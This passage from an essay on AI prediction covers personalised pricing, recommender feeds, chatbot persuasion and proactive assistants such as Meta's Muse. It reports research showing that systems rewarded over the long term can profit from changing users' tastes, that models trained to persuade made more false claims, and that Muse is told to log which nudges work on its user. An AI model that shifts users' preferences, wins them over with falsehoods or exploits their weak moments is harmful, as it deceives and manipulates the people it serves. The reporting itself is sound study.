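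Under the narrower claim, the shop may use its estimate to recommend the coat to Ruth and to give Colin a discount, but not to raise her price. That seems about right, but a recommendation can cost her more than a price rise. Suppose the shop also sells a £45 coat that would suit her equally well, and that without the estimate it would have listed its coats from the cheapest up. Ruth would have bought the £45 coat and gained £45. Showing her the £80 coat first costs her £35, nearly four times what she lost on the higher price. If interests are what matter, people should mind such rankings more than personalised prices. Perhaps they expect shops to push expensive goods and allow for it, or they don't notice.

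### What the evidence shows

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, examined documents from six companies that supply pricing software and advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC, 2025). Together the six had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, past purchases and even mouse movements. Some tools set prices while others ranked products, and a retailer could combine them, as the coat shop did. Several of the companies said they raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, though they have a commercial interest in saying so.

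In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shop shows a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first. It might guess from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the parent is too rushed to care much about price. In another, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy the medicine anyway.

Nobody knows how common personalised pricing is. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set prices. But some of the six companies denied that their tools set individual prices, and the FTC's draft *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) describes the extent of the practice as not well understood. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) mentions an investigation that found differences of up to 23% between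 shoppers in a grocery delivery platform's pricing experiments, but an experiment can assign prices at random, without predicting anything about the shopper. The article also mentions a television whose price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer pulled into the store's car park.

### Competition and discounts

Defenders of personalised pricing say that competition limits it. If a rival sells the coat for £80, Ruth can buy it there. The FTC agrees that most sellers face such competition. Competition protects customers who compare prices, but companies may also predict which customers won't and charge them more. In one of the FTC's examples, a ride-hailing company charges a user more because she has no rival's app on her phone.

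The number of sellers that can predict customers' preferences may also matter. The FTC cites a 2024 study by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can.

Another defence is that many buyers pay less, as Colin does. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the FTC that retailers often personalise prices to offer discounts. The limited research that the FTC reviewed suggests that profits tend to rise, that some customers gain while others lose, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. An advertised discount may also save the customer nothing, since the shop could raise the coat's list price to £95 and tell Ruth that £89 was a special offer. The Forum recommends comparing each price with the retailer's real internal baseline,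 but a retailer that sets a different price for every customer may not have a baseline.

Even a lower price can seem unfair to the person who gets it. In a 2020 study that the FTC cites, Anna Priester and colleagues found that people thought it less fair to set prices using personal information about individuals than to set them for broader groups. Colin might gladly take £16 off as a student but feel uneasy about the same discount if the shop had worked it out from his browsing. Both discounts serve his interests equally well, so a conflict of interest can't explain the difference. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology says consumers find it "viscerally offensive" that sellers size them up in this way (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). He points out that customers used to be more or less anonymous when a shop set its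 prices. His complaint is partly about what the shop knows, which also concerns privacy researchers.

The reason someone would pay more matters too. Ruth might be willing to pay £90 because she is well off, or because her old coat has torn and it is pouring. The estimate is £90 either way, but charging her more for being caught in the rain seems worse. In several of the FTC's examples, a business charges more to someone with a pressing need, such as a hotel guest travelling to a funeral or a recent victim of crime buying a security camera. According to Smalley, a whistleblower at a ride-hailing company said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Someone stranded at midnight may be much better off taking the ride at the higher price than refusing it. She objects to the company's use of a prediction of how stranded she was.

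### Disclosing personalised prices or banning them

New York State requires retailers to tell customers when they use personal data to set prices. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the requirement took effect on 10 November 2025, with exceptions for insurers and financial institutions. The state's attorney general must first order a business to fix the problem, and can then seek fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the law violated its members' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters, and the National Retail Federation (2026) has appealed. In January 2026 the attorney general wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart about reports that shoppers were seeing different prices for identical products. According to the law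 firm Proskauer, she suggested in the letter that the company's notices might not be clear enough.

The FTC's draft would extend a similar approach to the whole country. Under the draft, where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business should tell them that it has personalised the price, on what basis, and with what types of data. The agency had not published a final version by mid-November.

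Disclosure makes sense if the problem is a lack of consent. Once Ruth knows that £89 is the shop's estimate of what she would pay, she can go elsewhere. If the problem is that the shop profits at her expense, disclosure helps only if she has somewhere else to go. The draft takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price can still be unfair.

Some legislators have decided that disclosure isn't enough. Smalley lists bans in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and Seattle. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes New Jersey's ban as applying to groceries. New York City's council passed a wider ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026, but the mayor had not signed it two days later. A statewide ban had been waiting for the governor's signature since June.

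The city's bill has exceptions for discounts. A shop may reward members of a loyalty scheme for past purchases if it doesn't combine that history with other personal data, and it may offer veterans or teachers a discount if they volunteer the information. It couldn't offer Colin the coat for £64 based on his browsing, so he might go without it. But inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether £64 is a discount or £80 is a surcharge.

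### From one shop to a whole system

Losing £9 on a coat is a minor complaint, but it becomes more serious if a million other customers lose £9 too, or if every shop buys the same profile of Ruth and she can't find an honest price anywhere. Benn and Lazar think critics have paid too little attention to effects on this scale. By "automated influence" they mean using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with something meant to change their behaviour. The term covers advertising, recommendations, feeds and search results. They argue that three familiar objections to it are each rather weak as one person's complaint about one transaction, but much stronger as complaints about the system.

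They begin with privacy. Ruth's viewing record is about her, but she produced it together with the streaming service, so they doubt that she has a natural right to sole control of it. They also don't think it is wrong in itself to draw a sound conclusion from properly obtained facts. Ruth's consent doesn't settle what a company may do, because she has little real choice. A model trained on perhaps a fifth of users can make predictions about the others from details those users can't avoid sharing, such as the device they use. Once enough people have accepted tracking, Ruth gains almost nothing by refusing it, and her only real alternative is to give up the internet.

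Benn and Lazar worry more that automated influence makes it profitable to record everything. People fill their homes with televisions, speakers and doorbells that collect data, and a company or government that combined the data could observe nearly all of somebody's life. In their view, people are less free and less equal when others could do this, even if nobody does. They mention the founder of Uber, whose party trick was to bring up a display called "God View" that showed where all the company's customers were.

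Their second objection is exploitation, which they define as deliberately using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would never accept if the two were more equal. A company that gives Ruth free services for her data hardly exploits her, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare people's data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle. Its pieces belong to millions of people, and each piece has many duplicates. Somebody who buys a full set cheaply still has to assemble it, which is expensive.

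But users as a group are indispensable, and together they have let a few companies keep most of the money, knowledge and power that their data makes possible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data, a decision that Benn and Lazar think belonged to elected officials. If users could bargain together, they would demand better terms, but personalised services make it harder for them to organise because each person sees different things.

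The remaining objection is manipulation. Most targeted advertisements fail, and Benn and Lazar argue that an attempt with little chance of success wrongs its target less than one that is almost certain to work. Across millions of voters, though, small chances can add up to enough votes to decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation", and their main concern is that it gives a few people power over a whole population. Manipulation can do damage even when it fails, because if Ruth believes software has programmed her opponents' opinions, she has little reason to argue with them, and only the companies know whether she is right.

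### A crisis of legitimacy

Benn and Lazar describe a crisis of legitimacy in which technology companies lack a justification for their power over people. A government can justify such power by its election, but a company has only the consent of users who clicked "accept", which Benn and Lazar think counts for little.

Benn and Lazar see no good candidate for an authority that could remedy this by imposing common rules. Asking the companies to guard people's data or promote accurate news would make them even more powerful. Giving governments the same access to people's lives would be worse, because governments already have extreme power over their citizens. Governments also tend to regulate technology badly, and they have no authority outside their borders. Benn and Lazar conclude that people need new ways to govern the system collectively, but they don't say what those would be.

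The pricing laws suggest the situation is a little less hopeless. A city council can ban a use of data without acquiring the data. New York City's bill would also let shoppers ask a business that offers custom discounts which personal data it considered in setting a price, and how. The answers would give shoppers some of the knowledge that Benn and Lazar say people lack, though an answer to one shopper reveals little about a whole market.

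The structural argument explains Ruth's original reactions less well. Her film history can serve the same incentives as her news reading, and a few large companies could dominate either business. If the concentration of power is the problem, she has some reason to worry about the road movie too. Benn and Lazar could reply that control over political information is more dangerous than control over film suggestions. That is plausible, but then the danger comes partly from what the predictions are about, and the reply relies heavily on Elster's point about choices that affect everyone.

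### Predictors with nothing to sell

A predictor can also wrong somebody without gaining anything. Suppose Ruth's brother reads her diary to find out what she wants for her birthday. He buys the right present, and she is furious. The editor who hides hospital failures so that Ruth will reach the correct conclusion has no selfish motive either. Opposed interests are therefore best treated as a warning sign. When a doctor takes money from a drug company, patients have reason to check the prescription, but the drug may be the right one. A doctor who takes no money can still ignore what patients want.

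Suppose Ruth gets her news from a public broadcaster that has no advertising or shareholders and uses her reading history to recommend stories. On the simpler version of the view, she should welcome this, since the broadcaster makes no money from what she reads. But it may need high audience figures to defend its funding, which gives it much the same reason as a commercial feed to keep her reading. And if its engineers train the recommender on clicks because clicks are easy to count, it may fill her page with alarming stories about hospitals where a booking scheme failed, even if the scheme worked at just as many others and everyone at the broadcaster is public-spirited.

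A public broadcaster also has a duty to people other than Ruth. It might show her a debate about a land tax when she wanted a gardening programme, because voters ought to hear the debate. Whether that serves her interests depends on whether they include being a well-informed citizen, and she and the broadcaster may disagree about this. If they do, her complaint is stronger when she can't switch the recommendations off.

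Benn and Lazar's argument gives us reason to ask who controls the recommender. The broadcaster has a stronger case if the public can find out how the ranking works and has some say in it, and if Ruth can easily get her news elsewhere. If ministers choose the editors and can adjust the ranking, she has reason to object even if every recommended story suits her.

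## Does prediction change what people want and believe?

The public broadcaster's recommender learns from what Ruth reads, but what she reads also affects her. After a spring of alarming hospital stories, she may enjoy alarming stories more or think worse of hospitals, and the recommender is then making predictions about someone whose tastes or beliefs have changed slightly. This complicates the defence that prediction gives people what they want, because the recommender may have helped create those wants.

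Experiments show that feeds and chatbots can shift political opinions a little. The evidence about tastes is weaker, and its most dramatic results come from simulated users.

### A model of changing tastes

Suppose Ruth's liking for thrillers is a number between 0 and 1, and that every week it moves a tenth of the way towards the share of thrillers among the films her streaming service shows her:

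new liking = old liking + 0.1 × (share of thrillers − old liking)

If she starts at 0.2 and the service shows her nothing but thrillers, her liking rises to 0.28 after a week and about 0.72 after ten. But a service that shows her only what she already prefers changes her too. If it shows her nothing but road movies, her liking for thrillers falls from 0.2 to 0.07 in ten weeks, although nobody meant to narrow her tastes. They would stay as they were only if thrillers made up exactly a fifth of what she saw. (The model assumes that people come to like what they see. If Ruth gets bored with road movies instead, her tastes will move the other way.)

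Suppose the service's catalogue has many good thrillers and few good road movies. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that Ruth is either a road-movie fan or a thriller fan. As a road-movie fan, she clicks on three films a week if the service shows her road movies and one if it shows her thrillers. After four weeks of thrillers, she becomes a thriller fan and clicks on five a week.

| Total clicks after | Road movies throughout | Thrillers throughout |
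|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12 | 4 |
| 8 weeks | 24 | 24 |
| 52 weeks | 156 | 244 |

A system rewarded for each week's clicks will keep showing road movies indefinitely to a viewer who likes them. A system rewarded for a year's clicks can get 88 more clicks over the year by changing her tastes, even though this means four weeks of fewer clicks.

Whether Ruth is worse off depends on whether we judge by the tastes she started with or the tastes she had at the time. If a click stands for one unit of enjoyment, her year of thrillers was worth 244 units by her tastes at the time. By the tastes she started with, it was worth 52, a third of what the road movies would have given her.

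Carroll and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. The recommender they trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that served current tastes. When they scored the same viewing by users' original tastes, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the other got 1.99. They then trained a recommender that also had to score well by users' original tastes and by the tastes users would have developed if they had seen items at random. Its engagement score was lower, at 5.28, but it scored 6.21 by original tastes.

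The simulated users drifted towards whatever tastes were convenient, a rule borrowed from economic theory. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing users' tastes would be a successful strategy. Their result shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists on a real service.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) made the argument more general. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system breaks even after two rounds and is ahead after three. The paper also proves a theorem for cases where a person can change only once, irreversibly. If the change raises the long-run average reward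 the system can earn, a system rewarded over a long enough period will always do best by causing it.

Rewarding only short-term results would remove that incentive but create others. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces readers' trust in the service, and that loss affects a system's reward only if the reward covers a longer period. YouTube explored longer periods partly for that reason. Systems could instead be judged by what a person originally wanted, but a therapy chatbot built that way would keep encouraging any unhealthy habits of thought its user already had. The paper compares eight possible targets for such systems and finds that each either rewards some unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it would often do nothing.

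### Have recommenders changed anyone's tastes?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks feeds already change what people want. In his book *Human Compatible* he writes that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, calls this a bold and surprising claim and asks what supports it.

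Direct evidence is hard to get. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) explains that experiments on real platforms tend to be short and depend on what the companies allow, while simulations can run for any length of time but rest on assumptions about how people behave. Tastes probably change over months or years, so a short experiment could easily miss the change.

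*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

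The researchers think the campaign mainly changed the recommender's estimate of its users, rather than the users' tastes. On their account, some viewers had liked celebrity videos all along, but the recommender underestimated how much and rarely showed them any, so it never collected the clicks that would have corrected its estimate. The campaign put celebrities in front of these viewers, and once they responded, the recommender gave them more celebrity content of other kinds.

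A man who starts watching celebrity clips may have had a hidden liking for them or may have acquired one. His clicks would look much the same either way, and he may not know which it was. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) gives a theoretical model of a consumer who learns her own tastes from experience while a provider chooses which experiences she has. What she can learn depends on which features appear together. If every road movie a service offers Ruth is also a comedy, she can't tell whether she likes road movies or comedies. The service can therefore affect what she believes about her tastes without changing how much she would enjoy any particular film.

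A laboratory study comes closer to measuring a change in liking. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), volunteers used three music recommenders of differing accuracy while researchers recorded their brain activity and pupil size. Each recommender gave a cue that the listener would like or dislike a song. The cues changed people's ratings, even of songs they already liked or disliked, and had more effect when people trusted the recommender. Trust grew quickly when the recommender was accurate, and it lasted. So a system that predicts well may gain the power to make its later predictions come true. However, people gave these ratings just after a cue, so the change in their opinions may not last.

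Streaming companies could answer much of this question with experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week experiment that showed each of eight groups of about a million Netflix users more of one category, such as unscripted programmes or titles in a particular language. The experiment tested the paper's estimates of how much recommendations affect what people watch. Netflix could repeat it, then end the boost and see whether the group shown more unscripted programmes was still searching for them six months later.

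### Switching a feed on and off

The best-known experiments on feeds found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics led by Andrew Guess worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. The experiments ran for three months and included more than 20,000 users of each platform. The chronological feed greatly changed the political content people saw, and they spent less time on the platforms.

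Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, got a different answer because they tested switching the ranked feed on as well as off. They recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023, when the site let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. About three-quarters were already using the ranked feed, which was the default. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed the 4,965 who finished. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

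| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the left-hand column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Across all questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect but one that took only seven weeks. Switching the ranking on or off did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

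The researchers attribute the lopsided result to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the ranked feed. Suppose Ruth follows 100 accounts and the ranked feed introduces her to ten political activists, whom she also follows. If an experimenter then turns the ranking off, she still sees the activists' posts, so she has little reason to change her opinions back. Turning the ranking on makes a real difference to someone who has never used it, because it introduces him to activists he hasn't come across before.

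Consistent with this, people who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Meta's experiment only tested turning the ranking off, in people who had used it for years, so it could have found no effect even if the ranking had influenced them earlier.

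That doesn't prove it did, because the quarter of users who started on X's chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might explain both their choice of feed and their reaction to losing it. Facebook and Instagram may also have had less effect than X. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook altogether have found some political effects. In 2018 giving it up reduced polarisation, and in 2020 it may have reduced support for Trump, though that result fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance.

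The experiment on X tested the feed as a whole, so it also can't show how much of the effect came from predicting what each person wanted. The ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological one to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from activists. If it had only matched people with their existing politics, Democrats should have seen less conservative material, but its share of the political posts in their feeds rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Democrats may have argued with those posts and the system counted their replies as interest, or the system may have favoured conservative posts for everyone.

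*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment on X. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved those posts up or down in people's feeds as they browsed. The experiment covered 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. The researchers removed nothing from the feeds, and one of them says users couldn't notice the reordering.

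Two differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Moving hostile posts up or down changes what is most likely to affect how people feel about their opponents, whereas swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. The studies also asked about different things. People can form an opinion about a new criminal investigation within weeks but seldom change party over a summer, so a null result on party loyalty is compatible with a real effect on opinions about the news.

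### Chatbots and tailored messages

A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, but a political party can now also have software talk to Ruth directly. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how persuasive such conversations are, conducted around the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for one side.

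*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Across the experiments, the effects were much larger than those usually found for political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

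In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes conversational AI persuasive, using 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, reports that these two methods mattered far more than model size or personalisation. Even small models that anyone can download could be effective.

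The models persuaded people mostly through information, and they were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reaches the same conclusion from both sets of experiments. Some of the claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This suggests that a party's chatbot might not win people over with good evidence.

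A chatbot also changed more minds by talking with people than by giving them a single written message. This is consistent with the weak result for personalisation, because personalisation in the experiments meant only that the model used information about the person to tailor its case. Any chatbot in a conversation responds to what the person says. If Ruth objects that more surgeons would cost too much, it can answer that objection without knowing her age, her personality or what she looked up last week.

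Earlier research on tailored messages had raised larger hopes and fears. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people with product advertisements matched to personality. Matching raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%. Critics pointed out that Facebook's own software helped decide who saw each version, so the people who saw matched and unmatched advertisements may have differed in other ways. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages on 8,587 people, including messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals using data about them. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones.

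So the newer experiments give little support to Cambridge Analytica's boast that it could move voters by fitting messages to their personalities. But a party can also use prediction to decide which subject to raise with each voter, such as hospitals with Ruth and fuel with her neighbour. The chatbot experiments didn't measure how much a party gains by finding the voters who already care about a subject, because the researchers chose the question and paid people to discuss it.

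They may also overstate what would happen outside a study. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to a real campaign. Knowing this could have made them more wary, in which case an undisclosed chatbot would be more persuasive. But getting a Trump supporter to spend six minutes talking to a Harris chatbot would be the harder task in a real campaign.

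### Suggested words

When Ruth writes an email, her phone predicts how each sentence will end and offers to finish it. She can ignore the suggestion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions can change what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from an assistant that had been secretly set to argue for one side.

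Sentences written with an assistant that favoured social media were twice as likely to argue in its favour as sentences by unaided writers. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had this assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The assistant that opposed social media shifted opinion about as far the other way. Each effect was around 0.2 standard deviations.

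Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The slant in the posts was largest among those who finished quickly, but it persisted among those who took four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

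*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured testing. The opinions of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted less in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, so the effect doesn't come only from the information. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, though these users chose not to accept them and may have differed from the rest.

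The other experiment tested whether warning people that the assistant was biased would reduce its influence. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and weeks later had them write about one of these topics. They warned some people before the writing task and others immediately afterwards. People who were warned still moved towards the assistant's views about as much as people who weren't.

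Warnings have worked elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, volunteers sorted tissue samples with help from an AI system that made some mistakes, and those who had been warned adopted fewer of them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed common misconceptions about economics with ChatGPT, which changed fewer minds when they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps this is because a volunteer can look again at a tissue sample and someone arguing with a chatbot can put its claims down to its politics, while a person who has just typed an argument herself has nobody else to distrust. The researchers suggest several mechanisms like this, including that people work out what they think partly from what they have written, but their experiments weren't designed to test which is right.

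If warnings don't help, telling Ruth that her writing assistant is slanted won't protect her. That is a problem for the idea that disclosure makes an influence acceptable.

In both studies, though, the researchers deliberately biased the predictions. Jakesch and colleagues noticed that the model's suggestions tended to follow a writer who argued firmly for one side, so they inserted hidden instructions into her text to steer the suggestions back toward the intended view. Without this interference, the assistant would have predicted each writer's words more faithfully and might mostly have confirmed what she already thought. Neither study measured that confirming effect. A widely used assistant could still favor one view because of its training, and shift millions of people's opinions slightly toward it without anyone intending this. Nobody yet knows how long the shift lasts, since the experiments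 measured opinions soon after the writing.

### The missing comparison

The political effects in these experiments are real but mostly small. There is too little evidence about shoppers' tastes to say whether they change less than voters' opinions, and the existing evidence, such as the music study, gives no reason to think tastes are fixed. The experiments therefore don't support a sharp contrast between the two. Matching messages to the person had its most striking reported success with product advertisements and little effect in politics, the reverse of what many people fear.

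The measurements aren't comparable either, because researchers who study politics usually ask people what they think, while those who study shopping and entertainment usually count clicks, purchases or hours. Nobody can say whether a 2.18% rise in time spent on a video app is a larger change in a person than a 2-point drop in her feelings about Republicans.

Gauthier and colleagues come closest to comparing politics with entertainment, though that wasn't their main aim. X's ranked feed was 21.5% more likely than the chronological one to show posts from entertainment accounts, and it was also more likely to show posts from activists. People who switched to the ranked feed then followed more conservative activists, but entertainers did not make up a larger share of the accounts they followed. This might mean that political loyalties are easier to shift than tastes in entertainment, or that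 people already followed the entertainers they liked. The survey had no question about whether their tastes had changed.

None of these studies used the same predictor on the same people to see whether it changed a taste as much as a political opinion. To test this, a company could randomly assign volunteers to four groups, one for each combination of personalised or unpersonalised films and news. After six months, it would give everyone the same unpersonalised service for another three. At each stage, researchers would ask people to choose films from the full catalogue and answer questions about current affairs, without showing them recommendations. If Ruth's taste in films changed as much as her opinion of hospitals, the size of the change couldn't explain why she minds one and not the other.

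## What proactive assistants predict and how users respond

Four services made the five guesses about Ruth. A single assistant could now make most of them, because it can read her email, do her shopping and summarise the news. Such an assistant is proactive if it starts conversations or acts without a specific request.

OpenAI tried a milder version in 2025 with Pulse, a feature that offered ChatGPT users suggestions they hadn't asked for. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) describes Pulse and mentions that some people already found the chatbot's memory of past conversations intrusive. The assistants released in 2026 can also take actions.

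Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only to adults in the United States (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for a user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, then remembers what the user's friends can't eat before inviting them to dinner.

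OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, look up the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once she approves. Since 28 October, Dots have been able to start text conversations with some American subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

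Muse spread quickly. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) put it at 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads on 6 October. By 21 November it had passed 10 million downloads, according to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, though people can download an app without using it. OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December at no extra cost.

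### From an email to an offer

Ruth's streaming service worked from a table of ratings, while an assistant like Muse uses messages and emails and keeps its estimate of her as notes in ordinary language.

Suppose Ruth has a dentist's appointment at three on Thursday, and her manager emails to move a meeting to half past two. The assistant reads the email and updates its notes, which already record that she missed an appointment in March and hates making phone calls. It predicts that she will miss the dentist and would rather move that appointment than the meeting. She usually answers messages on the train, so the assistant chooses 8.15 to offer to rebook. Her reply goes into the notes and affects the next prediction.

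A proactive assistant has to make at least three guesses: whether Ruth has a problem, how she would like to solve it, and when she wants to hear about it. If each guess is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A film recommender can be wrong far more often without annoying her, because she sees its suggestions only when she is choosing a film.

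Some of these guesses are based on things Ruth has said, and others on patterns in her data. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, write that people find it much harder to understand an action based on such patterns, because they may not know the patterns exist. If Ruth once told the assistant that she hates telephoning, she will see why it offered to rebook. But she may not know that she answers messages mostly on trains, so an action based on that habit could confuse her.

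*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early trial by the journalist Casey Newton, who found his Dot highly capable. It helped complete an insurance form by finding his lease and searching city websites, and it declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. Unless he had told it how to handle clashes, it had to guess that he would rather decline the request than move something else.

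### What Muse writes down

TIME's article is the most detailed account of how one of these assistants, Meta's Muse, builds a profile of a user. It draws on Meta's instructions to Muse, which users can open in the app's file browser.

Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people she has mentioned or who appear in messages it has read. The pages cover how she met them, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in her social group. Every night, Muse analyses the day's conversations. Meta instructs it to infer the user's goals, including those she has "not said out loud", and to record which prompts she responds to. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

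An assistant can help by inferring a goal the user hasn't stated. If Ruth has been reading about nursing courses and sending gloomy emails about her job, an assistant such as Muse could tell her about an application deadline she would have missed. But people often keep a goal to themselves because they haven't decided whether they want it. If Muse treats a passing thought as a plan and keeps suggesting courses, Ruth may apply partly because of the suggestions, and Muse's notes would then record a successful prediction.

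The example about nudges after 10 p.m. is harder to defend. A parent might answer at that hour because the children are asleep and she finally has time to think, while someone else might answer because she is too tired to argue. The notes would look the same for both, and whether nudging the tired person is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. The shoe shop whose advertisement reached Ruth on a Sunday night relied on this sort of information.

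According to the instructions, Muse agents also "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and that agents don't share them directly with one another. Removing names protects Ruth from being recognised, but it doesn't protect Farah from a nudging technique that worked on Ruth and might also work on her.

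Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. The spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can help them, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget specific things. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. By default, it trains its models on people's interactions with Muse, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* points out, but users can opt out.

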